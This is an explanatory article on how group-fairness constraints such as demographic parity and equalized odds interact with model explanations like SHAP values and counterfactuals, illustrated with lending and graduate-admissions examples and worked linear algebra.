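# Group-fairness constraints and model explanations in automated decision systems

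## Group fairness, explanations and the ways they can disagree

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The model turns facts about a person into a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision. Regulators and critics often want such a system to be balanced across groups and to give a reason for each decision. The groups differ in a protected attribute (written Z from here on), a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers have mostly worked on balance and explanation separately, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) observe in their survey of the overlap, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

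Group-fairness constraints and requirements to explain decisions can both apply to a single loan refusal. Suppose a lender sets separate cut-offs for two groups of applicants, A and B, so that it approves the same share of each. It turns down an applicant from group A who scores 50 because her group's cut-off is 53. She would have passed before the lender balanced its approval rates, when the cut-off was 50 for everyone. The lender also has to give her reasons, as US lenders must by law, so it sends a letter citing low income and high debt. Both reasons are true, and both lowered her score. But she lost the loan when the cut-off rose, and the letter doesn't mention cut-offs.

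### Two criteria and why they conflict

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. If Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval and Z for the applicant's group, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B). Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also takes outcomes into account. For a lender, the true positive rate (the share approved among applicants who would repay) and the false positive rate (the share approved among those who would default) must each be the same in every group.

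Say each group sends 100 applicants, and 80 would repay in group A but only 40 in group B.

| Rule | Group | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off (50) | A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65 of 100 |
| One cut-off (50) | B | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 45 of 100 |
| Separate cut-offs (53 for A, 46 for B) | A | 52 of 80 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 55 of 100 |
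| Separate cut-offs (53 for A, 46 for B) | B | 34 of 40 (85%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 55 of 100 |

The single cut-off satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 20 points. Switching to separate cut-offs, or group thresholds, achieves demographic parity but violates equalized odds. Ten people in group A lose a loan because of the change, including the refused applicant, and eight of the ten would have repaid.

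Choosing different cut-offs wouldn't satisfy both criteria. If a share p of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, or FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of p, their approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. In that case the lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay, and the score is useless. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove the general version in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. They also show that the most accurate score generally violates equalized odds when repayment rates differ, so most real cut-offs would not satisfy it as the single cut-off in the table does.

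Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that even a perfect predictor violates parity when repayment rates differ between the groups. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but this criterion uses the recorded outcome as the measure of merit, and that record may reflect past injustice.

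The criteria also reduce a lender's profit by different amounts. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate the profit of a lender who makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Hardt and colleagues could move the cut-offs but not retrain the score, which, according to *Classification*, may make the constraints look more expensive than they need to be.

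### Where a constraint can act

A fairness constraint requires one of these criteria to hold exactly or nearly. Engineers can impose it on the data, the training or the outputs.

Reweighting acts on the data by changing how much each past case counts. In lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, each case's weight is the overall frequency of its outcome divided by the frequency of that outcome in the person's own group. In the example, 60% of all applicants would repay but only 40% of group B would, so each repayer in B counts 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times, while each repayer in A counts 0.75 times. Each defaulter counts twice in A and two-thirds of a time in B. The weighted data then hold 60 repayers and 40 defaulters in each group, and group membership alone no longer predicts repayment. Income and debt may still follow different patterns in the two groups, so reweighting does not guarantee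 equal approval rates.

During training, engineers can add a penalty so that the computer minimises error + λ × (gap between groups). A larger λ makes the groups more balanced but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Alternatively, engineers can use constrained optimization, which sets a limit on the gap and searches for the most accurate model within that limit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that intervening during training can give the best results for a given criterion, though it requires access to the raw data and the training process. Either method gives the lender a different model with its own weights.

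The remaining option is to leave the model alone and change how its outputs are turned into decisions, as the invented lender did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites a proof that the best rule under demographic parity always applies a threshold to each group. Equalized odds often requires randomization as well. In the credit-score study, Hardt and colleagues gave each group two cut-offs. Everyone above both qualifies, and people between them qualify with some probability. Two people in the same group with the same score can therefore get different decisions, with no characteristic that explains the difference.

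The usual objection to group thresholds is that they use Z openly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and a lender with a visibly different cut-off for each race would risk a claim under it.

### Attributions and counterfactuals

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the model's output. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for a particular person and its average output. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed,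 taken over every order in which the person's features could be revealed one at a time.

For a linear model with independent features the calculation collapses to

SHAP value of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight and xⱼ the person's value. Suppose the lender's score gives half a point per thousand dollars of income, takes off 0.4 points for each percent of income that goes to debt, and gives two points per year in the current job. The applicant earns $30,000 against an average of $50,000, which contributes −10. Her debt takes 45% of her income against an average of 30%, which contributes −6. Her eleven years in the job, against an average of four, contribute +14. The average score is 52, and 52 − 10 − 6 + 14 = 50.

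This sum works only if it starts from the average output. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models starts from the intercept alone, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the correct version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Real features are seldom independent (income and debt burden surely move together), and the paper's main warning is that methods that assume independence can give badly wrong attributions, even for a linear model.

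A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend such explanations for understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a better one next time. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) define an explanation more strictly, as a set of features that changes the decision when all of them are set to reference values, such as the average, but not when only some of them are. With average income the applicant would score 60, and with average debt 56. Both scores clear the cutoff of 53, so each feature is a complete explanation by itself.

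The SHAP values explain her score of 50, and they would be the same if the cut-off were 40 and she had received the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much a feature's effect on the score can differ from its effect on the decision, using a system that approves a case whenever x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ is at least 1. When all three features equal 1, the score is 22 and x₃ has the largest SHAP value (10, against 6 for each of the others). But x₃ has no effect on the decision, because the score without it would be 2, which is still above the threshold.

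One could instead compute SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision, which correctly gives x₃ zero and x₁ and x₂ 0.5 each. But a system that scores x₁ × x₂ produces the same values, even though changing either feature flips its decision and the original system's decision flips only when both change. A refused applicant therefore can't tell from the attributions whether she needs to change one feature or both.

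### Four kinds of disagreement

**The model relies on different features.** When engineers penalise a gap during training, the model's weights change, including those on proxies (features that carry information about Z), and the attributions change with them. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained models with and without an equalized-odds constraint and compared how SHAP values ranked the features. On records of US criminal defendants, the rankings with and without the constraint had a correlation of 0.95 for logistic regression, a simple linear method, and 0.67 for a neural network (1 means the same order). The new explanation may describe the new model accurately, but it can include a feature whose weight is due more to closing the gap than to predicting the outcome, and the applicant has no way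 to know this.

**The explanation omits the adjustment that decided the case.** The refused applicant's attributions cover income, debt and job tenure because those are the inputs to the score, and the group threshold is applied afterwards. A counterfactual explanation covers the whole decision system, so it could show that she would have got the loan had she belonged to group B, where the cut-off is 46. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user set a penalty for changing each feature, and an infinite penalty on gender makes their search skip it, however much it affects the decision. This is sensible because nobody can act on advice to change sex. However, a lender who does this can send the applicant a list of true counterfactuals that leaves out the relevant one.

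Some post-processing methods leave even less of a trace. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia et al., 2018) describes the general approach as changing some people's predicted labels until the group requirement holds. Group rates are averages, so the requirement doesn't determine whose labels are changed.

**An explanation can suggest fairness or unfairness that the outcomes do not show.** Many explanation methods fit a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Fidelity measures how closely the simple model reproduces the complicated model's behavior. Dai and colleagues argue in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) that the simple model need not share the complicated model's fairness properties. This matters because readers of explanations often lack the data to check the outcomes directly.

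Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the demographic parity gap of the imitation minus that of the model equals the difference between the groups in the imitation's average error, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the lender approves 55 of 100 applicants in each group, and the imitation wrongly approves five more in A and wrongly refuses five in B. The imitation agrees with the lender on 95% of cases in both groups, but its approval rates are 60% for A and 50% for B.

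In other cases the explanation is accurate but the outcomes are misleading. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in group. Both are approved, so the approval rates look balanced, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more generously for the other. They call this procedural bias. Their example requires a model that takes Z as an input, since otherwise the two applicants would get identical scores and attributions.

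**Equally fair models can lead to different explanations.** The lender could have reached parity at 65% by lowering only group B's cut-off, in which case the applicant would have her loan, or at 45% by raising only group A's, in which case she would have missed by more. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences between equally fair models. On five datasets, they used several fairness methods to train models of similar accuracy and fairness, then listed the people whose decision each method had changed. Fewer than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them. The study compared decisions, not explanations, but a person whom one model refuses and another accepts is owed an explanation for refusal only under the first.

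### When the explanation ought to change

A fairness constraint may be meant to end a model's reliance on a tainted feature, in which case the explanation should change. UTICalc, a tool that estimates a young child's risk of urinary tract infection, originally took race as an input because its developers had seen a statistical association. Anderson and Visweswaran recount that later analysis found this built racial bias into the tool. If an explanation still listed race as a reason after the tool was repaired, the repair would have failed.

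Hardt and colleagues construct two cases that show how hard it can be to tell a good change from a dubious one. In the first, the language an applicant speaks at home reveals her group but has no other connection with repayment, while her financial record predicts repayment directly. The most accurate score uses both. The best score under equalized odds drops the language, and so does its explanation, which is a desirable change. In the second case, income alone determines the chance of repayment, and income differs by group. The most accurate score is just income, but the best score under equalized odds is income minus a correction for group membership, so the explanation now includes group membership as a reason.

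Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that outcomes, groups and both scores have identical joint statistics in the two cases. No test on those quantities can tell the cases apart. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the features mean and how they came to be related to the group.

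## Theory of how a parity constraint changes the features a model uses

When income alone predicts repayment and differs by group, the most accurate score under demographic parity is income adjusted for group membership (Z). A lender allowed to use Z can make this adjustment directly, but many lenders are not allowed to. Leaving Z out achieves little by itself because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other features often reveal it. A model that must satisfy parity without Z has to make the adjustment through those other features, and it can give weight to some that are unrelated to the outcome.

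### A linear illustration

Suppose a lender predicts the profit on each loan with a score, which is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, each expressed as a difference from its average. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights b that minimize the average squared error. The lender then requires the score to have zero covariance with group membership, Z. With two groups, this means both must have the same average score.

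Let S be the matrix of the features' variances and covariances with one another, and let c list each feature's covariance with Z. Replacing b with other weights w raises the average squared error by (w − b)′S(w − b). The new score's covariance with Z is c′w, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of c. Minimizing the added error subject to c′w = 0 gives

S(w − b) = −μc, and so w = b − μS⁻¹c,

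where μ is whatever number makes the constraint hold. Putting this w into c′w = 0 gives μ = (c′b)/(c′S⁻¹c), and therefore

w = b − S⁻¹c × (c′b)/(c′S⁻¹c).

S⁻¹c contains the least-squares weights for predicting Z from the same features. The constrained score is therefore the old score minus a multiple of an estimate of the applicant's group, even though Z is not an input.

Some invented numbers show what this does. Let the first feature be time at the current address and the second income, both in standard deviations from the average and independent of each other. Only income predicts profit, so b = (0, 1). Both features run higher in group A, time at address more so, with c = (0.6, 0.3). Because the features are independent with unit variance, S drops out of the formula. Then c′b = 0.3 and c′c = 0.45, their ratio is 2/3, and

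w = (0, 1) − 2/3 × (0.6, 0.3) = (−0.4, 0.8).

Time at address now counts against an applicant, even though it is irrelevant to profit, and the weight on income has fallen by a fifth. These new weights raise the squared error by 0.2. Giving income no weight would also have brought the covariance to zero, but it would have raised the squared error by 1. Time at address is useful because it is a better indicator of group than income is, so subtracting some of it lets the lender reach zero covariance while keeping most of the information in income.

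Now take an applicant whose income is one standard deviation above average and who has lived at her address for two standard deviations longer than average. With independent features, each SHAP value is again the weight times the distance from the average:

| Model | Time at address | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Constrained | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves her under the old weights and refuses her under the new ones. The only negative item in her explanation is her long residence. The explanation describes the constrained model correctly, but she would probably conclude from it that long-term residents are worse borrowers, which is false here. The calculation is the same whichever group she belongs to, so if she is in group B, she is refused a loan because of a constraint that was meant to help her.

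A weaker constraint distorts the model less, but its explanations and accuracy don't change in proportion. If the lender only halves the covariance, the weights become (−0.2, 0.9). The change in the weights, and so in the attributions, is half as large, while the added error is a quarter as large (0.05). A lender that monitors only accuracy could easily miss the change in its explanations.

Zero covariance is a relaxation of demographic parity. It equalizes the groups' average scores, but approval rates depend on how many people clear the cut-off, so they can still differ if one group's scores are more spread out. Engineers use such substitutes because an approval rate changes only when somebody crosses the cut-off, which makes it awkward to optimize. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) lists the covariance constraint among the common approaches and shows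 that, with two groups, each training case influences this constraint exactly half as much as it influences a relaxed form of demographic parity.

Other linear methods transform the features before fitting the model. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) regresses the features on an estimate of Z and keeps only the residuals. If the estimate is right and there are two groups, the residual for income is the applicant's income minus her group's average, so an attribution to "income" refers to that difference rather than to her actual income. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) separates the predictive directions in the data into a part shared with Z and a part orthogonal to it, and lets the engineer choose how much of the shared part to keep. Keeping none of it in the loan example again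 gives weights in the proportion −0.4 to 0.8.

### Group thresholds are the most accurate route to parity

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) ask which decision rule is the most accurate under demographic parity. They assume that the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, given the features and Z. Suppose a rule refuses someone in group A while approving another member of A who is less likely to repay. Swapping the two decisions makes the rule more accurate and leaves both groups' approval rates unchanged. The best rule has no such swaps left, so within each group it approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above some cut-off. The argument also works when the lender only has to keep the gap or the ratio between approval rates within a limit.

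Without a constraint, the most accurate rule uses a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. The lender can close the gap by refusing people in the favoured group who are just above 0.5 and approving people in the other group who are just below it. Changing these decisions loses the least accuracy, because either decision was almost equally likely to be right. One changed decision also moves the approval rate of a small group more than that of a large one. Lipton and colleagues therefore change decisions in order of how much of the gap each closes per unit of accuracy lost. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the resulting cut-offs as 1/2 + t/(2 × group's share of applicants) for the favoured group and 1/2 − t/(2 × group's share) for the other, with t just large enough to meet the constraint.

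Suppose group A supplies a quarter of the applicants, group B supplies three quarters, and t = 0.03. The cut-offs are then 0.56 for A and 0.48 for B. Two applicants, one from each group, have the same features, and Z adds nothing to the prediction once those features are known. Both score 0.53, with identical SHAP values. The lender refuses the applicant from A and approves the one from B. An explanation of the score can't account for the different decisions, because the two scores are the same.

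The lender could instead explain the margin, which is the score minus the cut-off. The average cut-off over all applicants is 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.50. In the version of SHAP that treats the features as independent, group membership contributes −0.06 to the first applicant's margin and +0.02 to the second's. So an attribution can show the effect of a group threshold if the lender explains the margin and includes Z as a feature.

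Some would object to the decisions themselves, since the two applicants differ only in group. A formal version of the principle that similar people should be treated similarly limits the difference between two people's predictions to a fixed multiple of the difference between the people. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that the most accurate predictor under demographic parity is incompatible with this rule, as is any non-trivial optimal compromise between parity and accuracy.

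### What happens when the model may not use Z

Many methods use Z during training but do not take it as an input afterwards, as in the linear example. Lipton and colleagues call these methods disparate learning processes. They prove that, at the same approval rates, such a model is never more accurate than group-specific thresholds, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

If the other features determine Z exactly, some formula g computes Z from them. Any rule that uses Z can then be rewritten to use g instead, so barring Z does not change which decisions are possible. A sufficiently flexible model could apply the cut-offs of 0.56 and 0.48 this way, and its explanations would attribute the effect of group membership to the features g uses.

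Usually the features reveal Z only in part. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate rule for this situation. The cut-off becomes

1/2 + (t/2) × [P(A | features)/share of A − P(B | features)/share of B],

so it depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, judging by her features. With the shares and the t used above, this simplifies to 0.48 + 0.08 × P(A | features). (A lender would generally need a different t to reach parity without Z, but 0.03 will do to show the effect.)

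Suppose two applicants both belong to group B. One has a 53% chance of repaying, but her features make her look 90% likely to be in group A, so her cut-off is 0.552 and the lender refuses her. The other has a 50% chance of repaying and looks only 20% likely to be in group A, so his cut-off is 0.496 and he gets the loan. The lender refuses her, despite her better chance of repaying, because her features are more typical of group A. Lipton and colleagues call this discrimination within groups, and a single threshold for all of group B could not produce it.

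Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that any predicted score that satisfies parity without using Z, however inaccurate, must fail to preserve the original order within some group. They assume that the best unconstrained predictor violates parity and that no one's features determine their group with certainty.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a score satisfies parity and preserves the order within each group. We can then recover the unconstrained prediction from the new score by stretching and compressing the scale, perhaps differently in each group. But the same features can occur in either group, and since neither the prediction nor the score uses Z, people with the same features get the same values of both, whichever group they are in. The two groups must therefore share one conversion. Since parity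 gives them the same distribution of new scores, they would also have the same distribution of unconstrained predictions, contrary to the assumption. The theorem counts ties as failures, so a score that is the same for everyone also breaks the order, even though it ranks nobody below a weaker applicant.

Divol and Gaucher also show that, for two groups and under mild conditions, the most accurate of these scores depends only on the unconstrained prediction and a measure of how strongly the features indicate one group or the other. A feature can thus affect the score purely because it helps predict Z, as time at address did in the linear example.

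In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) find that the best predictor still uses the same two quantities when the lender only penalizes the gap between groups instead of requiring full parity. The choice of penalty affects whose predictions change. A penalty based on how far predictions must move for the groups to match adjusts everyone's prediction a little. One based on how many people receive unequal predictions enforces parity for some people and leaves the rest unadjusted. Two lenders with the same tolerance for inequality could therefore owe the same applicant quite different explanations. Generali Lince and colleagues also warn that guessing each person's group and then applying the correction meant for known groups generally fails to reach parity.

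### Hair length and graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on invented hiring data for 2,000 people. On average, women had less work experience than men (5 years against 11) and longer hair, and past hiring had depended only on experience. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest. In training, they used a constraint developed by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between the prediction and Z.

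The unconstrained model used experience and hired men at a higher rate. The constrained model nearly equalized the rates (women's was about 105% of men's) by giving credit for long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, were rejected because their hair was short, while some long-haired men benefited. Hair length plays the same role as time at address, but with the opposite sign, because long hair is associated with the group that has less experience. An accurate explanation for one of the rejected women would have to list short hair as a reason.

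Lipton and colleagues concede that nobody would knowingly use hair length in a hiring model. Their second study used real features from the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science at a large US university, collected over 11 years. The records included country of origin, interest areas and test scores, along with faculty reviewers' judgments of whether each applicant was above the bar. Admission rates for men and women were within 1% of each other, so the researchers added bias by changing 25% of the admitted women to rejections. They trained on half of the records and tested on the other half.

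The constraint changed the decision from admission to rejection for 43 applicants in the test half, including 5 women. Each of the five had features more typical of men. Features other than gender predicted gender only weakly. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was which 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even so, applicants with features more typical of men tended to lose places, while those with features more typical of women tended to gain them.

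Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, later described how this affected the program. Subfield was one of the proxies, so the constrained model favoured applicants in areas that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalized those in male-dominated areas such as machine learning. This left women in machine learning worse off, even though that field most needed them. If applicants learned of this from their explanations, women would have a reason to avoid the fields where they were already scarce.

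Five women among roughly 4,500 test cases is a small number, and the bias was synthetic. The study shows that the harm can occur with ordinary features and weak proxies, but not how often it occurs in practice.

Group thresholds did better on the same data. Without a constraint, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The constrained model raised this ratio to 77.6%, the most it could achieve. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, where the protected attribute was gender or marital status. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

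| Dataset | Unconstrained | Constrained, without Z | Group thresholds at the same accuracy as the constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Thresholds came closer to 100% every time. The size of their advantage is less informative, because the constrained method relies on an approximation and sometimes made the results worse. On the credit data, it lowered both the ratio and the accuracy (from 0.82 to 0.74). A better method without Z might narrow the difference, but by the theorem it could not outperform thresholds built on the true probabilities.

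### The case for open thresholds

Lipton and colleagues conclude that, legal considerations aside, using Z openly is better. Group thresholds keep the order within each group, so nobody loses a place to a weaker candidate from their own group. An organization can choose thresholds that only ever help the disadvantaged group. Thresholds are also easier to discuss, because a policymaker can debate whether 0.56 and 0.48 are the right numbers, while the setting that controls a training penalty means little to anyone outside the engineering team.

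They also argue that with group thresholds, the score remains an estimate of the probability of repayment, and the adjustment for balance comes afterwards. A constraint during training mixes the two, which makes it unclear what the model's output represents. An attribution that divides up this output is unclear in the same way. In the linear example, the −0.8 for time at address is part of a correction for group, but it appears in the same list and the same units as the +0.8 for income.

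The open approach allows an honest explanation but doesn't guarantee one, because US lenders have a legal incentive to explain only the score. An explanation of the constrained model at least identifies a feature that affected the decision about the applicant, even if she can't tell why it did. Banning Z also gives developers a reason to add features that predict only group membership, since these can improve a constrained model. Lipton and colleagues consider this incentive perverse.

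Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some people regard thresholds themselves as a form of discrimination. The optimality proof also assumes that the lender knows the true probabilities, but a lender with little data on one group may estimate them badly.

### Equalized odds

Lipton and colleagues note that their results do not directly apply to criteria such as equal true positive rates. Zeng and colleagues later proved that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to equalize true positive rates or false positive rates, and derived such thresholds for equalized odds when a small gap is allowed. Exact equalized odds can still require the randomization that Hardt and colleagues used. When the model may not use Z, the thresholds for true and false positive rates again depend on the probability of group membership, so proxies for Z still affect its decisions.

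The linear example carries over too, in a milder form. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, replace equalized odds with a condition on covariances. The score may be correlated with Z, but only to the extent that its correlation with the outcome Y accounts for it:

Cov(score, Z) × Var(Y) = Cov(score, Y) × Cov(Y, Z).

The solution has the same form as before, except that c gives way to

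v = c − Cov(features, Y) × Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y).

Suppose profit equals income plus random noise of the same variance, unrelated to Z. Then v = (0.6, 0.15), and the weights become about (−0.24, 0.94), compared with (−0.4, 0.8) under zero covariance. Time at address still counts against the applicant, but less.

If there were no noise, income would predict profit perfectly, v would be (0.6, 0), and the weights would stay at (0, 1). Under this version of equalized odds, the distortion arises because the features predict the outcome imperfectly, so a lender can reduce it by collecting better features. Under zero covariance, the weights would be (−0.4, 0.8) no matter how well income predicted profit.

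Woodworth and colleagues also found a case in which adjusting a classifier's outputs after training works badly. Suppose Z matches the outcome 90% of the time and the only other feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier outputs Z. Since that output contains only Z, a later correction can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring it, which leaves the classifier no better than a coin toss. Imposing the constraint during training yields a classifier that uses the other feature, is right 80% of the time and satisfies equalized odds. Here the constraint also improves the explanation, because a relevant feature replaces Z. This failure doesn't contradict the optimality of group thresholds, because that result assumes the first stage produces true probabilities, and a yes-or-no output lacks the information the thresholds need.

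### Biased labels

In all these theorems, accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcomes. If past reviewers were biased, the most accurate rule that satisfies parity is the one that most closely matches their biased judgments.

How much this matters depends on the form of the bias. In the admissions study, the researchers changed admitted women to rejections at random, so each woman's recorded chance of admission was 75% of her true chance and the ranking among women stayed the same. A model that estimated the recorded chances correctly could undo the bias by changing only the cut-offs, without reweighting any feature. A cut-off of 0.375 for women and 0.5 for men gives the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone on the unbiased records.

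Bias that falls unevenly within a group is harder to correct. Suppose the reviewers had undervalued only the women in machine learning. The records would then rank these women too low among women, and a single threshold for all women would not change that ranking. A constrained model without Z might push them down further, since it penalizes applicants in male-dominated fields. To correct the bias, the model would have to give women in machine learning extra credit for their subfield. The gap in admission rates would not be enough for either method to detect this, because even and uneven bias could produce the same gap. Fazelpour and Lipton argue more generally that a disparity alone is not enough to identify its cause, and that one has to know the cause before choosing a remedy.

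## Theory of what an explanation can and cannot show about group fairness

A lender that leaves group membership (Z) out of its model can truthfully tell every applicant that her group contributed nothing to her score. The groups' approval rates may still be far apart because their incomes and other features differ. Applicants and outside critics rarely have the data to check those rates, so they are tempted to judge a system's fairness from its explanations. Whether this works depends on what the explanations measure.

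### Using Z and depending on Z

A score depends functionally on Z, an applicant's recorded group, if changing Z while holding her other features fixed can change the score. It depends statistically on Z if its distribution differs between the two groups. Demographic parity requires that the score not depend statistically on Z. A score equal to income has no functional dependence on Z, but it violates parity when incomes are distributed differently in the two groups. Subtracting a correction for group from income makes the score depend functionally on Z, but can make it satisfy parity.

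The most common version of SHAP treats features as independent and assigns zero attribution to any feature the model ignores. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) show that zero attribution for sex doesn't guarantee similar outcomes for men and women. They trained a model on Adult, a public US census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then retrained it so that sex no longer influenced the output, and the attribution for sex fell to zero. The demographic parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The retrained model relied more on marital status and household role, which carry much of the same information as sex. A developer can also deliberately make a model's explanations look fair while hardly changing its decisions.

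In one special case, the attribution for Z does show whether parity holds. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that if a model is linear and uses Z as a feature, and all its features are independent of one another, then Z has zero attribution exactly when parity holds. Z can then affect the score only through its own weight. Real data rarely meet these conditions.

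Another version of SHAP accounts for the dependence between features and can give Z a nonzero value even when the model does not use Z. Suppose the score is income. Revealing an applicant's group before her income moves the expected score from the overall average to her group's average, while revealing it afterwards changes nothing. Z's SHAP value is therefore half the difference between these two averages, and it is zero only if the groups have the same average income.

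Equal average scores do not guarantee parity. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a feature x takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, Z is the square of x, and the score is x. The average score is zero in both groups, Z = 1 and Z = 4, so Z gets zero attribution under either version of SHAP. But with a cut-off of 1.5, half of the Z = 4 group passes and nobody in the Z = 1 group does.

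### Dividing the parity gap among the features

Begley and colleagues propose to explain the gap itself, which is the average output in group A minus the average output in group B. They weight each person's output by 1 divided by her group's share of the population, with a minus sign for group B, so that the average of the weighted outputs equals the gap. They then calculate Shapley values for each person's weighted output, keeping her weight fixed while the features vary, and average them over everyone. This gives one fairness Shapley value per feature, and these values add up to the gap.

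The weights average to zero, so for a linear model under the common version of SHAP the calculation reduces to

fairness Shapley value of feature j = wⱼ × (average of xⱼ in A − average of xⱼ in B).

Take the lender whose parity constraint gave time at address a weight of −0.4 and cut the weight on income from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the groups are equally large, and group A averages 1.2 standard deviations more time at address and 0.6 more income. (These differences match the earlier covariances of 0.6 and 0.3 if Z is +1 for A and −1 for B.)

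| | Time at address | Income | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correction | −0.48 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Constrained model | −0.48 | +0.48 | 0 |

An applicant refused by the constrained model saw her long residence listed as a negative and could not tell why. As the table shows, the weight on time at address offsets the gap that income creates. The middle row can be computed because Begley and colleagues train the correction as an addition to the existing model, and the Shapley values for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' Shapley values. Their corrected model showed the same pattern on the census data. Marital status and other features still widened the gap, but sex and household role offset them almost exactly.

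Shifting weight from sex to its proxies changes the contributions of individual features but not their total, which equals the gap, so the shift can't hide the gap. Anyone who can calculate these contributions already has the model's outputs and each person's group, and could compute the gap directly. The decomposition adds information about how much each feature contributes to the gap. Begley and colleagues also decompose accuracy in a parallel way, which helps in judging whether to keep a feature. In the unconstrained census model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and also contributed heavily to the gap.

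The decomposition also explains only the output it divides. If a lender applies group thresholds to an unchanged score, the values for the score still add up to a gap between groups even though the approval rates match. The lender would have to decompose the approvals instead, with Z as a feature. The method also describes a whole population. Begley and colleagues consider the values for single individuals less relevant, so these would not be suitable as reasons in a refusal letter.

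*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) first treats the groups as the players. Each group's Shapley value is half of (overall approval rate + its own rate − the other group's rate), divided by a baseline rate. With a single cut-off, the lender in the first example approved 65% of A, 45% of B and 55% overall. If the baseline is the 60% of all applicants who would repay, the values are 0.625 for A and 0.292 for B. The difference, 0.333, is the 20-point gap in approval rates divided by the baseline, so the values are equal exactly when the approval rates satisfy parity.

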